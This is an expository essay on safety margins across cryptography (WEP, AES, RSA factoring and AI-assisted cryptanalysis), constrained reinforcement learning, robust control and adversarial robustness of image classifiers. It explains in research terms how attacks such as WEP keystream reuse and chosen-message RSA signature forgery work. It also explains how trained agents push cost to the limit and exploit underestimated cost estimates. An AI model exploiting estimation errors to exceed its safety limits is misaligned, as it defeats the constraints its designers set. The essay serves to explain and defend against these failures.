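In its simplest form, this method uses a secret as long as the block. If the adversary's computing power is limited, a much shorter secret is enough. Guruswami and Smith credit the computer scientist Richard Lipton with showing that the sender and receiver can share a short random seed and expand it into a long string. An adversary with limited computing time cannot tell this string from a truly random one. This version relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse.

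Guruswami and Smith studied what a sender and receiver can achieve without a shared secret. In their codes, the sender makes random choices while encoding that the receiver does not know in advance. The results depend on what the adversary can see.

Codes can reach a rate of 1 − H(p) against an adversary who knows the code and the message but must choose which bits to flip without seeing the transmitted block. Guruswami and Smith built the first codes that reach this rate with efficient encoding and decoding. In their codes, the sender hides the instructions for undoing the shuffle and removing the random string inside the block. The receiver can find and read these instructions despite the errors, but the adversary doesn't know where they are and so cannot target them.

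An adversary who can see the block is much harder to stop. If the adversary can change more than a quarter of the bits, a very simple attack prevents the receiver from identifying a single correct message. The adversary picks another valid block at random, which usually differs from the sent block in about half its positions. At each position where the two differ, the adversary tosses a coin and copies the other block's bit if it lands heads. This changes about a quarter of the bits, and the receiver cannot tell which of the two blocks was sent. The attack needs so little computation that limiting the adversary's computing power does not prevent it.

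The receiver can still recover a short list of candidate messages that almost certainly includes the right one. Codes that allow this at rates close to 1 − H(p) exist even against an adversary with unlimited computing power, but when Guruswami and Smith wrote, nobody knew how to build efficient ones for binary messages. They built them by limiting the adversary to a fixed amount of computing time, which keeps the instructions hidden from it. This limit makes the decoding practical but does not by itself identify the right message on the list.

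The sender can sign the message digitally before encoding it, and the receiver can then discard any candidate without a valid signature. The receiver checks signatures with the sender's public key, so the two no longer have to share a secret.

Each of these guarantees holds only within a threat model, a statement of what an adversary can do. If the code allows for flips in a tenth of the block and the adversary can flip a third of it, a shared secret will not protect the message.

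### Message authentication codes and key length

Borisov and colleagues recommended fixing WEP with a message authentication code, which also relies on a shared secret. The code is a short tag that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver, who has the same key, recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. If the code is well designed, an attacker without the key cannot predict the tag for a new message, even after seeing many valid tags.

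Guessing is then the attacker's best option. Each guess at a 32-bit tag has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of succeeding, the same as the chance that CRC-32 misses random corruption. The secret key extends that protection to changes an attacker chooses. But an attacker can keep guessing, and at 1,000 packets a second would make 4.3 billion guesses in about 50 days. Designers therefore use longer tags. HMAC-SHA1, the example Borisov and colleagues give, produces 160-bit tags.

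The attacker can also search for the key, and each added key bit doubles the number of keys to try. The WEP standard specified a 40-bit key because of American export restrictions. There are about 1.1 trillion such keys, and a machine that tests a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes. Some manufacturers sold a version with a 104-bit key, and trying every key of that length would take the same machine about 640 trillion years. Longer keys add very little work for the defender, and ten more bits offset a thousandfold increase in the attacker's speed.

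The longer key did not make WEP secure, because the attacker did not need to search for it. WEP generated each packet's keystream from the secret key and a 24-bit number that it sent unencrypted. There are only 16.8 million such numbers, so a busy access point would use them all in less than half a day. A device that picked them at random would have about an even chance of repeating one within 5,000 packets. Over time, an attacker could build a table of every keystream and use it to decrypt all later packets. The table would take up about 24 gigabytes for either key length, because its size depends on the 24-bit number.

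### Spare rounds in a cipher

Ciphers need a second kind of margin because there may be a mathematical shortcut that is faster than trying every key. The Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, is the most widely used cipher in which both sides share the same key. It scrambles data in 16-byte blocks by repeating a short sequence of steps called a round. In each round, AES replaces every byte according to a fixed table, moves the bytes around, mixes them together and combines the result with key material. The last round skips the mixing. AES runs 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key.

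After one or two rounds of AES encryption, the output still contains patterns that an analyst can trace back to the key. More rounds make the patterns harder to find. Cryptographers measure the safety margin by attacking versions of the cipher with fewer rounds. By 2013, they had attacks on seven of the ten rounds of the 128-bit version that were faster than trying every key, but still far too slow to use. The other three rounds were a margin against better attacks.

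These spare rounds guard against a new mathematical idea. Nobody can put a probability on that risk, just as nobody can put one on the errors in a theory that part of a safety factor covers.

AI models have started to produce such ideas. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One is a new attack on AES with a reduced number of rounds, which does not threaten the full cipher. The other significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Neither attack affected any system in everyday use.

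The attack on HAWK shows how much a single idea can weaken a scheme. According to *Quantum Security & PQC*, it reduced the work of recovering a HAWK-512 key from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to at most 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about four trillion. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they would take 84 years to give an attacker the same advantage. For the larger HAWK-1024, the work fell from 2²⁸⁸ operations to at most 2¹⁸².

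### How factoring has worn down RSA keys

RSA, which is used for encryption and digital signatures, has a longer record of its safety margin shrinking in this way. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor that number into the two primes can work out the private key.

Trying every possible divisor of a 1024-bit number could take up to 2⁵¹² steps, but better methods need far fewer. The best known is the number field sieve. In the lecture notes *CSE291-14* (2022), Thomé gives its cost for a number N, which in full is

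exp[(1.923 + o(1)) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

where o(1) stands for a correction that shrinks towards zero as N grows. Without the correction, the formula gives about 2⁸⁷ steps for a 1024-bit number and 2¹¹⁷ for a 2048-bit one. Doubling the length of the key multiplies the attacker's work by about a billion. That amounts to one doubling of the work for every 34 added bits, compared with one for every added bit when the attacker has to try every key.

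Factoring records show how far attackers have come. Researchers first factored a 512-bit challenge number in 1999. In 2026, McPherrin used a desktop processor to factor 512-bit keys that the Netscape browser had trusted in the 1990s (*I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, 2026). A few days earlier, someone had factored an 862-bit number, the largest until then. An Anthropic researcher broke that record 16 days later by factoring an 896-bit number (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026).

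The researcher, Stephen Weis, had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one processor running for a year. By the formula above, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. If the software scaled the same way, a 1024-bit number would take roughly 900 GPU-years, which a large organisation could afford.

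### Cheaper attacks on 1024-bit RSA

In November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, guided by cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on 1024-bit RSA cheaper. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

One of the attacks forges a digital signature without factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes how an academic group had already done this in September. The attacker needs access to a device that will sign data the attacker chooses. Many standards add fixed data (padding) to a message before signing it, partly to make forgery harder. According to WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), the agents found that padding gives no extra protection if the attacker controls about half or more of the padded block.

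Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that DeepMind's forgery took the equivalent of 391 years on one processor core, compared with 1,380 for the September experiment. Antipov also reports that factoring the same key would take between 500,000 and a million core-years. The length of an RSA key measures how hard the key is to factor, so it greatly overstates the protection against an attacker who only wants to forge a signature.

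This attacker also needs the signing device to answer about four billion signing requests. DeepMind tested the method on a simulated device with a known test problem. Antipov notes that the attack does not apply if the device itself calculates each message's hash, a short digest that stands in for the message. As with the lower cap on the beams, the defender can gain more by restricting what the attacker controls than by adding strength.

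The other result concerns attacks on many keys at once. Because RSA keys come in standard lengths, an attacker can do one large preliminary calculation and reuse it for every key of the same length. *Batch NFS* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) had already shown that this reduces the effort per key. WATTBA reports that DeepMind's agents found a method that would break each additional 1024-bit key with about one-thirtieth of the effort of earlier bulk methods. The figure comes from a mathematical model because nobody has implemented the method yet, and Antipov adds that the preparation takes about as much effort as breaking one key. A margin that is adequate for a single key may therefore be too small when thousands of people use keys of the same length.

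These results did little immediate harm because the original margin wore out slowly enough for most users to move to longer keys first. McPherrin notes that the web's certificate system abandoned 1024-bit RSA more than a decade ago. The American standards agency NIST has also long ruled out new signatures with such keys, although it still allows software to check old ones.

### How much time is left to replace a key

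A defender who relies on replacing keys has to stay ahead of attackers, and may have less time to do so. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public (ABC News, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses*, 2026), but they moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

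The replacements are under attack too. Several days earlier, Anthropic had released four papers on the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. One describes new methods that a quantum computer could use against them, and the other three support the security of the same type of encryption. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the new attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe, which is an enormous margin for now.

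How urgently a key needs replacing depends on what it protects. If the owner of a signing key retires it before forgery becomes practical, receivers can reject any later signature made with it. But an attacker can copy encrypted data now and wait for a better method of attack. According to ABC News, the US National Security Agency has said that adversaries are already doing this. A new key cannot protect existing copies, so the original key must withstand every improvement in attacks for as long as the data needs to stay secret.

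## Agents trained under a cost limit

Cryptographers can often calculate how much work a longer key adds for an attacker. Designers of learning agents set numerical limits on quantities such as the damage an agent may cause, but they usually have to estimate those quantities. Training then searches for the behavior that earns the most reward within the limits, and it can exploit errors in the estimates.

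### Reward, cost and the allowance

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, to raise the total reward. To include safety, designers can add a second number, the cost, which rises when the agent does something harmful, such as entering a hazardous area.

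Training has to maximize the expected total reward J_r(π) of a policy π while keeping its expected total cost J_c(π) at or below a limit d. Both totals usually discount later steps, multiplying by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step into the future. In a common set of tests, a simulated robot drives to a goal while avoiding hazards, and researchers often set d to 25.

The limit applies only to the average cost per episode. An agent that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth still meets a limit of 25.

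### Why the best policy uses the whole allowance

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, if some policy meets the cost limit d but no policy with the highest possible reward does, then every policy that earns the most reward within the limit has an expected cost of exactly d.

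The proof mixes two policies. Suppose the best allowed policy, A, has a cost below d. Let B be a policy that maximizes reward without any limit. No such policy meets the limit, so B has a cost above d. B must also have a higher reward than A, because otherwise A would maximize reward without any limit while still meeting the limit.

Now toss a weighted coin before each episode, and follow B with probability λ and A otherwise. The results are weighted averages:

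J_r(mixture) = (1 − λ) J_r(A) + λ J_r(B)

J_c(mixture) = (1 − λ) J_c(A) + λ J_c(B)

The mixture earns more than A for any λ above zero, and its cost stays within the limit as long as λ is at most (d − J_c(A)) / (J_c(B) − J_c(A)). Since this bound is above zero, some mixture is allowed and earns more than A, so A was not the best allowed policy. The agent doesn't need to flip a coin between A and B, because there is always a single policy that takes each action in each state as often as the mixture does on average.

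Suppose the cost limit is 25, policy A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 15, and policy B earns 22 at a cost of 45. An agent that follows B a third of the time and A the rest of the time earns an average reward of 14 at an average cost of exactly 25.

The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them, and training may stop before it finds the best one. Fan and colleagues also calculate what a small change to the network can gain. Let g_r and g_c be the gradients of reward and cost, which point in the directions that raise each of them fastest. If a policy has an unused allowance of s, and training spends a fraction β of it by moving along g_c, the reward rises by about

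βs × (g_r · g_c) / |g_c|²

The gain is positive if the two gradients point partly the same way. If each unit of cost adds 0.4 units of reward, using half of an unused allowance of 5 adds about 1 unit of reward. The formula is accurate only when the unused allowance is small.

Fan and colleagues built an algorithm on this result. It pushes the cost up when the policy is below the limit and down when it is above. In one navigation task, the algorithm kept the cost near the limit and earned more reward than two existing methods, whose costs settled well below it. They measured success mainly by how close the cost came to the limit, so they counted the gap below the limit as waste, where a structural engineer might call it a safety margin.

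### What a buffer inside the limit protects against

A designer who wants to keep a margin m can tighten the limit to d − m. If some policy can meet the tighter limit, the theorem applies again and the best policy has a cost of exactly d − m. Training does not use up the margin, because a policy that did so would break the tighter limit. By contrast, the program that redesigned the square tube could use up the tube's fourfold margin against rippling because the design rules didn't require that margin.

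Training usually compares the limit d with an estimate of the cost. Let m be the buffer below the limit, and let e be how much the estimate for the chosen policy is too low. If the estimated cost is d − m, the true cost is d − m + e, which exceeds d whenever e is larger than m. For example, with a limit of 25, a buffer of 5 and an estimate that is 7 too low, the true cost is 27.

Even when cost estimates are accurate on average over all policies, training tends to favor policies whose cost is underestimated, because of the optimizer's curse.

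### Why cost estimates come out too low

Many methods estimate cost with a separate network, the critic. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate towards the cost of that step plus the discounted estimate for what follows. If the agent is over its limit, training tries to reduce the cost. In a method such as Q-learning, the update then assumes that the agent's next action will be the one with the lowest estimated cost:

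target = c + γ × min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the cost of the step, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated future cost of taking action a′ in the next state s′, and the minimum is over all actions a′.

The minimum of several cost estimates is too low on average, even if the individual errors average zero. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9.

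The error can accumulate because each estimate depends on later ones. Suppose every step costs 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the true future cost is always 10. Suppose also that every update uses the lower of two estimates with fresh errors of this kind, and that this lower value is on average 1 below the average estimate q. Then q settles where q = 1 + 0.9(q − 1), which gives q = 1, a tenth of the true cost.

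Some methods gradually shift the policy towards actions with a lower estimated cost instead of calculating this minimum. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that the same bias still arises, because the policy shifts towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

Gao and colleagues checked two established methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) changes the policy in small steps and predicts the cost of each change. PID Lagrangian penalizes cost and adjusts the penalty according to how far the agent is over its limit and how that excess is changing. The researchers ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, averaged the actual costs and compared the result with the critic's estimate. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated the cost during training in several environments.

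An error of this kind does more harm in a cost estimate than in a reward estimate. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that reward estimates only have to rank actions correctly. An agent still chooses the same actions if its reward estimates are all 7 too low, but if its cost estimates are all 7 too low, a policy with a true cost of 32 appears to meet a limit of 25.

Even with an accurate critic, CPO can exceed the limit because it predicts the new policy's cost from data collected under the old one. Its guarantee is

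J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2φ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where φ caps how far the policy can move in one update. The distance is a KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The quantity ε is the largest average change in expected future cost, in any state, that comes from switching to the new policy's actions. With the settings in Gao and colleagues' experiments, φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400ε. If ε is only 0.02, the guarantee still allows an overshoot of 28, more than the whole limit of 25. A designer who sized the buffer from this formula would have no allowance left.

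### Correcting the estimate

The simplest correction is to add a fixed amount to the cost estimate. Gao and colleagues tried constants of 3, 5 and 15. The agents earned less reward, and they broke the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. A likely reason is that a constant raises the estimate equally for safe and dangerous states, so it does little to steer the agent away from the dangerous ones.

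Gao and colleagues propose a remedy called MICE, which adds more cost near known dangers. It stores states in which the previous version of the policy incurred a cost. When the agent reaches a new state, MICE finds the ten most similar stored states and adds an extra cost that grows with the similarity. It also compares the critic's estimates with the costs the agent actually incurs, and gives the extra cost more weight if the estimates are too low and less if they are too high.

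Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which simulated robots run under a speed limit. They trained each agent for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25, and repeated the training with six random seeds. MICE significantly reduced violations while earning about as much reward as existing methods, or more. In the running tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The gap between estimated and measured cost shrank towards zero.

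These simulators gave the exact cost of every step, but Gao and colleagues note that real costs may be noisy. MICE also can't store a danger in its memory until it has encountered it, unless designers fill the memory from existing data.

Another approach is to train two critics and use the higher estimate. Gao and colleagues found that this reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, because the two critics' errors remained correlated. For agents that learn from recorded data, *Don't Trade Off Safety* describes training several critics and using their average estimate plus a multiple of their standard deviation, which makes the buffer larger where their estimates differ more. This can rule out some safe policies, and it offers little protection if all the critics have the same error.

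Designers can also reward the agent for staying below the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found that training is often unstable near the limit. Their method gives the agent a penalty based on x, the estimated cost minus the limit. The penalty is ηx when x is positive and ηα(e^(x/α) − 1) when x is negative, where η and α are positive constants. A negative penalty acts as a bonus, which levels off as the estimated cost falls, so the agent has little reason to become extremely cautious. Several standard methods earned more reward than this one in some tasks but failed to keep the cost below 25.

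This incentive creates a buffer that shrinks as taking risks brings more reward. If each extra unit of cost brings λ units of reward, and λ is less than η, the best policy has an estimated cost α ln(η/λ) below the limit. The buffer disappears when λ reaches η. Reducing α from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the buffer to a fifth of its size. When Hazra and colleagues made this change for two simulated running robots, the robots earned more reward but frequently broke the limit.

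### Buffers sized for the worst disturbance

Control engineers often state how large a disturbance can be and prove that the system stays within its limits for every disturbance up to that size, instead of estimating an average cost.

Consider a tank that overflows if its level rises above 100. At each step, a controller can add or remove up to 5 units, and a disturbance can then add or remove up to 2. If x is the level, u is the controller's action and w is the disturbance,

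next level = x + u + w

The designer requires the controller to choose u so that x + u is at most 98. The next level is then at most 98 + 2 = 100. The controller can always follow this rule, because even at a level of 100 it only has to remove 2 units, and it can remove 5. The same argument applies at every later step, so the tank never overflows.

An agent rewarded for keeping the tank full will aim for 98 every time, leaving only the required buffer. An adversary who controls the disturbance will add 2 every time. Together they can raise the level to exactly 100 but no further, however capable their search, because the proof covers every permitted action and disturbance.

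Many controllers plan several steps ahead. In model predictive control, the controller predicts the effects of a series of actions, chooses the best series, carries out the first action, and then measures the system and plans again. The robust version adds a buffer to each predicted step. If the system multiplies an existing error by at most L at each step, and each disturbance adds at most b, the error after n steps is at most

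b(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = b(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

For the tank, L is 1 and the sum is 2n. A plan that doesn't count on later corrections must therefore keep the predicted level for the tenth step at or below 80.

In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) used this kind of buffer for learned controllers. They trained a neural network to imitate a predictive controller and treated the difference between their outputs as another bounded disturbance. For a simulated drone, L was 1.05 and the disturbance bound was 0.151 per step, which gives a buffer of 9.4 after 29 steps. Buffers at both ends of each range removed about 19 metres of the drone's 60-metre altitude range and about 19 metres per second of its 50-metre-per-second velocity range.

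The network has to be accurate between its training examples as well as on them. Its error at any state is at most its error at the nearest example plus (L₁ + L₂) times the distance to that example, where L₁ and L₂ limit how quickly the original controller's output and the network's output change. For a simulated chemical reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues allowed a total error of 0.05, including up to 0.01 at the training examples. L₁ and L₂ were 3.15 and 3.5, so every state had to lie within about 0.006 of an example. Covering the reactor's four concentrations this densely took 6.4 million examples. Halving the distance would take about 16 times as many.

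In simulations of the reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues found no violations in 16,000 evaluated states. The network's largest error was 0.00086, far below the 0.05 they had allowed. The network ran about 35 times faster than the original controller.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions that matter against an adversary. The first is that the original controller's rate of change, estimated from 10,000 sampled states, is accurate. The sample could have missed a place where the controller's output changes faster. The second is that outside disturbances are random. The original controller may behave irregularly at a few exceptional states. Random disturbances have zero probability of landing exactly on those states, but an adversary could aim for them.

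### Filtering a learned agent's actions

A safety filter lets an agent learn freely but checks each action and replaces it if it is unsafe. In the tank, the filter would reduce any action that would push x + u above 98. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) proves a similar result for linear systems that change continuously. The filter's buffer is proportional to the largest possible disturbance. The system stays safe under any policy that meets the filter's condition and does not change its output too abruptly, whatever reward the agent was trained to maximize.

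Checking only the next step may not be enough, because a car can be on the road and already be moving too fast to stop. Reachability analysis works backwards from failure. It calculates a safety value V for each state:

V(state) = min{ℓ(state), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(next state)}

ℓ measures how far the system is from failure now. V is the closest it will come to failure from now on if the agent acts as well as it can against the worst permitted disturbances. If V is zero or less, those disturbances can force a failure whatever the agent does.

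In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) applied this method to robots that learn to predict the effects of their actions from camera images. They compared a filter that relied on the ordinary predictions with one that assumed the worst plausible outcome. In 1,000 simulated car runs with disturbances to the car's position, the failure rate was 21.8% with the ordinary filter and 2.1% with the worst-case filter. When the disturbance randomly reversed the steering, the rates were 11.4% and 3.8%. On a real robot arm, the worst-case filter cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

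The remaining failures are possible partly because the method only approximates the worst case. Seo and Bajcsy also have to decide which predicted outcomes are plausible. If they include too many, the search for the worst one can exploit errors in the learned model and find impossible dangers, making the robot too cautious. In the car tests, they used 1,000 recorded runs to choose a set of outcomes that should cover every step of a new run with 99% probability. This guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the recorded ones, which they may not if the agent has learned to behave differently.

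Sizing a buffer from data can still be worthwhile, because one sized for the worst case may leave too little room to operate. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) takes this approach for controllers that manage energy use in buildings. The resulting guarantee is a probability of staying within the limits, which is weaker than a proof covering every disturbance in a stated set.

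### When the model or the bound is wrong

If the disturbance can reach 3 instead of 2, an agent that aims for 98 can overflow the tank by 1 unit. This happens in one step out of six when disturbances are spread evenly between −3 and 3, but an adversary can make it happen every time. A disturbance of 6 is worse because the controller can remove only 5 units, so the level rises by at least 1 unit per step whatever the agent does.

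An error in the model has a similar effect. Suppose the pump moves 10% more than the model predicts. At a level of 93, the controller commands 5 units, the pump adds 5.5, and a disturbance of 2 brings the level to 100.5. A designer who knows about the error can treat it as an extra disturbance of up to 0.5 and lower the target from 98 to 97.5.

*Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) simulates three ways of controlling a vehicle's orientation under a persistent disturbance: a controller without a safety filter, one with a standard filter, and one with a filter designed for the disturbance. All three kept the vehicle within the safety limit when it started close to its target orientation. When it started further away, only the controller with the filter designed for the disturbance kept it within the limit.

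*Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that disturbances and incorrect model parameters also took a simulated aircraft outside its safe range despite a standard filter. It adds a recovery term that steers the aircraft back after it leaves. In the method of *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), planning for recovery shrinks the set of states that the filter can certify as safe. Recovery also helps only if the system survives the violation, as an aircraft may when it briefly exceeds a speed limit but not when it hits the ground.

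## Image classifiers under random and chosen noise

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "teapot". A neural network may do this well on ordinary photographs, even with a fair amount of random noise added, and still misclassify a photograph that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Most classifiers come with no proof of how much change they can tolerate, unlike the controllers with buffers for bounded disturbances. But the geometry is simple enough to calculate how much smaller a chosen change can be than a random one and still cause an error.

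### The distance to the decision boundary

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. With these numbers as coordinates, the image is a point in a space with d = 150,528 dimensions. The classifier calculates a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. Its decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores are equal.

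Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those values. A change of length 1 could take a single value from 0 to 1, or shift all 150,528 values by 0.0026 each, about two-thirds of one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. An image's safety margin is its distance to the decision boundary, which is the length of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer.

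### Why random noise has to be √d times larger

Suppose a classifier adds up an image's 150,528 pixel values and answers "day" if the total exceeds a threshold and "night" otherwise. Raising every value by 0.001 adds about 150 to the total. If each value instead goes up or down by 0.001 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by only 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.39. The random change has the same length as the chosen one but typically about 1/388 of its effect.

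The same ratio holds for any linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and answers according to the sign of the total. Write the score of an image x as w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. The decision boundary is then flat, and the most effective change points straight at it, along w. The smallest change that reaches the boundary has the length

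r = |w·x + b| / |w|

A random direction can be written as a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. Because the direction is random, each square averages 1/d, however the axes are rotated. If the first axis points straight at the boundary, the first number is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, and a random change of length t moves the image only about t/√d towards or away from the boundary. To cover the distance r, the change has to be about r√d long, which is about 388r when d = 150,528.

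If the noise adds an independent bell-curve error with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, it pushes the image across a flat boundary at distance r with probability Φ(−r/σ). This is the same formula as for the beams, with r/σ as the reliability index β. Suppose the boundary is 0.2 away and σ is 0.05. The noise then has a length of about 0.05 × 388 = 19.4, nearly a hundred times the distance to the boundary, but β is 4 and the classifier fails only about once in 32,000 tries. An adversary who knows the weights can make it fail every time with a change of length 0.2.

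The ratio grows with resolution, because doubling the width and height of an image doubles √d.

### Curved boundaries

Neural networks are nonlinear, so their decision boundaries can curve. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the ratio still holds if the curve is gentle enough. They also covered adversaries who can only add mixtures of m randomly chosen patterns. The smallest such change that crosses the boundary is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. With m = 1, this is the ratio for random noise. If m is only 1% of d, the factor drops from 388 to 10, so noise that is mostly random but slightly chosen is much more dangerous than purely random noise.

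To measure how sharply a boundary bends, Fawzi and colleagues fit a ball against it from either side at each point and take the largest one that stays within its region. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls over the whole boundary. A flat boundary has a curvature of zero. Their result requires

κr ≤ (0.2/ζ) × m/d

where ζ is a constant that is close to 1 unless m is small. If the adversary has m = d/1000 patterns, the balls must have a radius at least 5,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary.

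Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and values of m from d/4 down to d/100. The average change needed in the restricted search was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted size. In a separate demonstration, they altered a picture using only faint copies of three words. The picture looked the same as before, but a network labelled it "pineapple".

The evidence on curvature is weaker than the evidence on distances. The boundaries looked nearly flat in two-dimensional slices, and their curvature there satisfied the condition for m of about d/1000. The condition for purely random noise is at least 150 times stricter on images of this size, and the slices do not show that the boundaries meet it. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaced this condition with the weaker requirement that the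 boundary stay between two parallel planes near the image. Its estimates also matched experiments on large networks.

The ratio depends on how the size of a change is measured. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses only one pixel value. If size means the largest shift in any single value, random noise is about as dangerous to this classifier as a chosen change of the same size, because shifts in other pixels can't offset the shift in that one. For a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights, the ratio is again of the order of √d.

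### Certifying a radius with random noise

Adversarial training can widen the margin by searching for harmful changes to each training image and training the network to classify the altered images correctly. Researchers then measure robustness by attacking the finished network. If their attack fails, a better one might still succeed, and many published defences have been broken this way. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated length, the certified radius, can alter the classifier's answer for a given image.

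In randomized smoothing, the certificate comes from adding noise on purpose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a smoothed one, whose answer is the class that the original classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the image. The procedure for one image is:

1. Make 100 copies, add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and note the class that the original classifier gives most often.
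2. Make 100,000 more noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the true share, low enough that it has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and a certified radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise give no answer.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 97,900 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The lower bound is about 0.9776, Φ⁻¹(0.9776) is about 2.0, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0. The added noise has a length of about 194, so it masks any change of length 1.

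The proof considers the worst classifier that fits the count. Fix a change of length s, and ask which classifier would give "cat" to a share p of the noisy copies of the original image but to as few copies of the altered image as possible. The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary lies straight across the direction of the change. For that classifier, the share after the change is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ)

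which stays above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other classifier with the same count does at least as well.

The certificate covers only changes inside the radius, but it covers all of them, however much computing power the adversary has and however cleverly it searches. Cohen and colleagues show that any change even slightly outside the radius would alter the smoothed answer of some classifier with the same count, so no formula could extend the guarantee without more information about the network.

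The remaining 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate matters if someone has many images certified and keeps the ones that suit them. Lowering that chance to one in a million shrinks the radius in the example by less than 1%. Enlarging the radius is much harder, because R is only about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies agree, and a larger σ hides more of the picture. An adversary can also do some harm inside the radius. A faster version of the method uses fewer copies to answer without certifying, and it gives no answer when the vote is close. A change slightly smaller than R can make that happen often.

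Certification took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. According to Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, smoothing still typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image, and the network must be trained on noisy images to get useful radii. Their method is up to 494 times faster on small devices, but it treats the network as approximately linear around each image, so its certificates depend on how good that approximation is.

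Other designs build the limit into the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, meaning that a change of length s can move the list of scores by at most Ls. The certified radius is then

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

If L is 1 and the two scores are 3.0 and 1.6, the radius is 0.99, and one run of the network is enough to compute it. In an ordinary network, the same gap of 1.4 guarantees very little, because L is unknown or the available bound on it is enormous, and a tiny change to the image can erase the gap.

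### Certified and measured robustness in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier both gets right and certifies at a given radius. It has to count both because a wrong answer can also be stable, and a certificate shows only stability, as Brau and colleagues point out.

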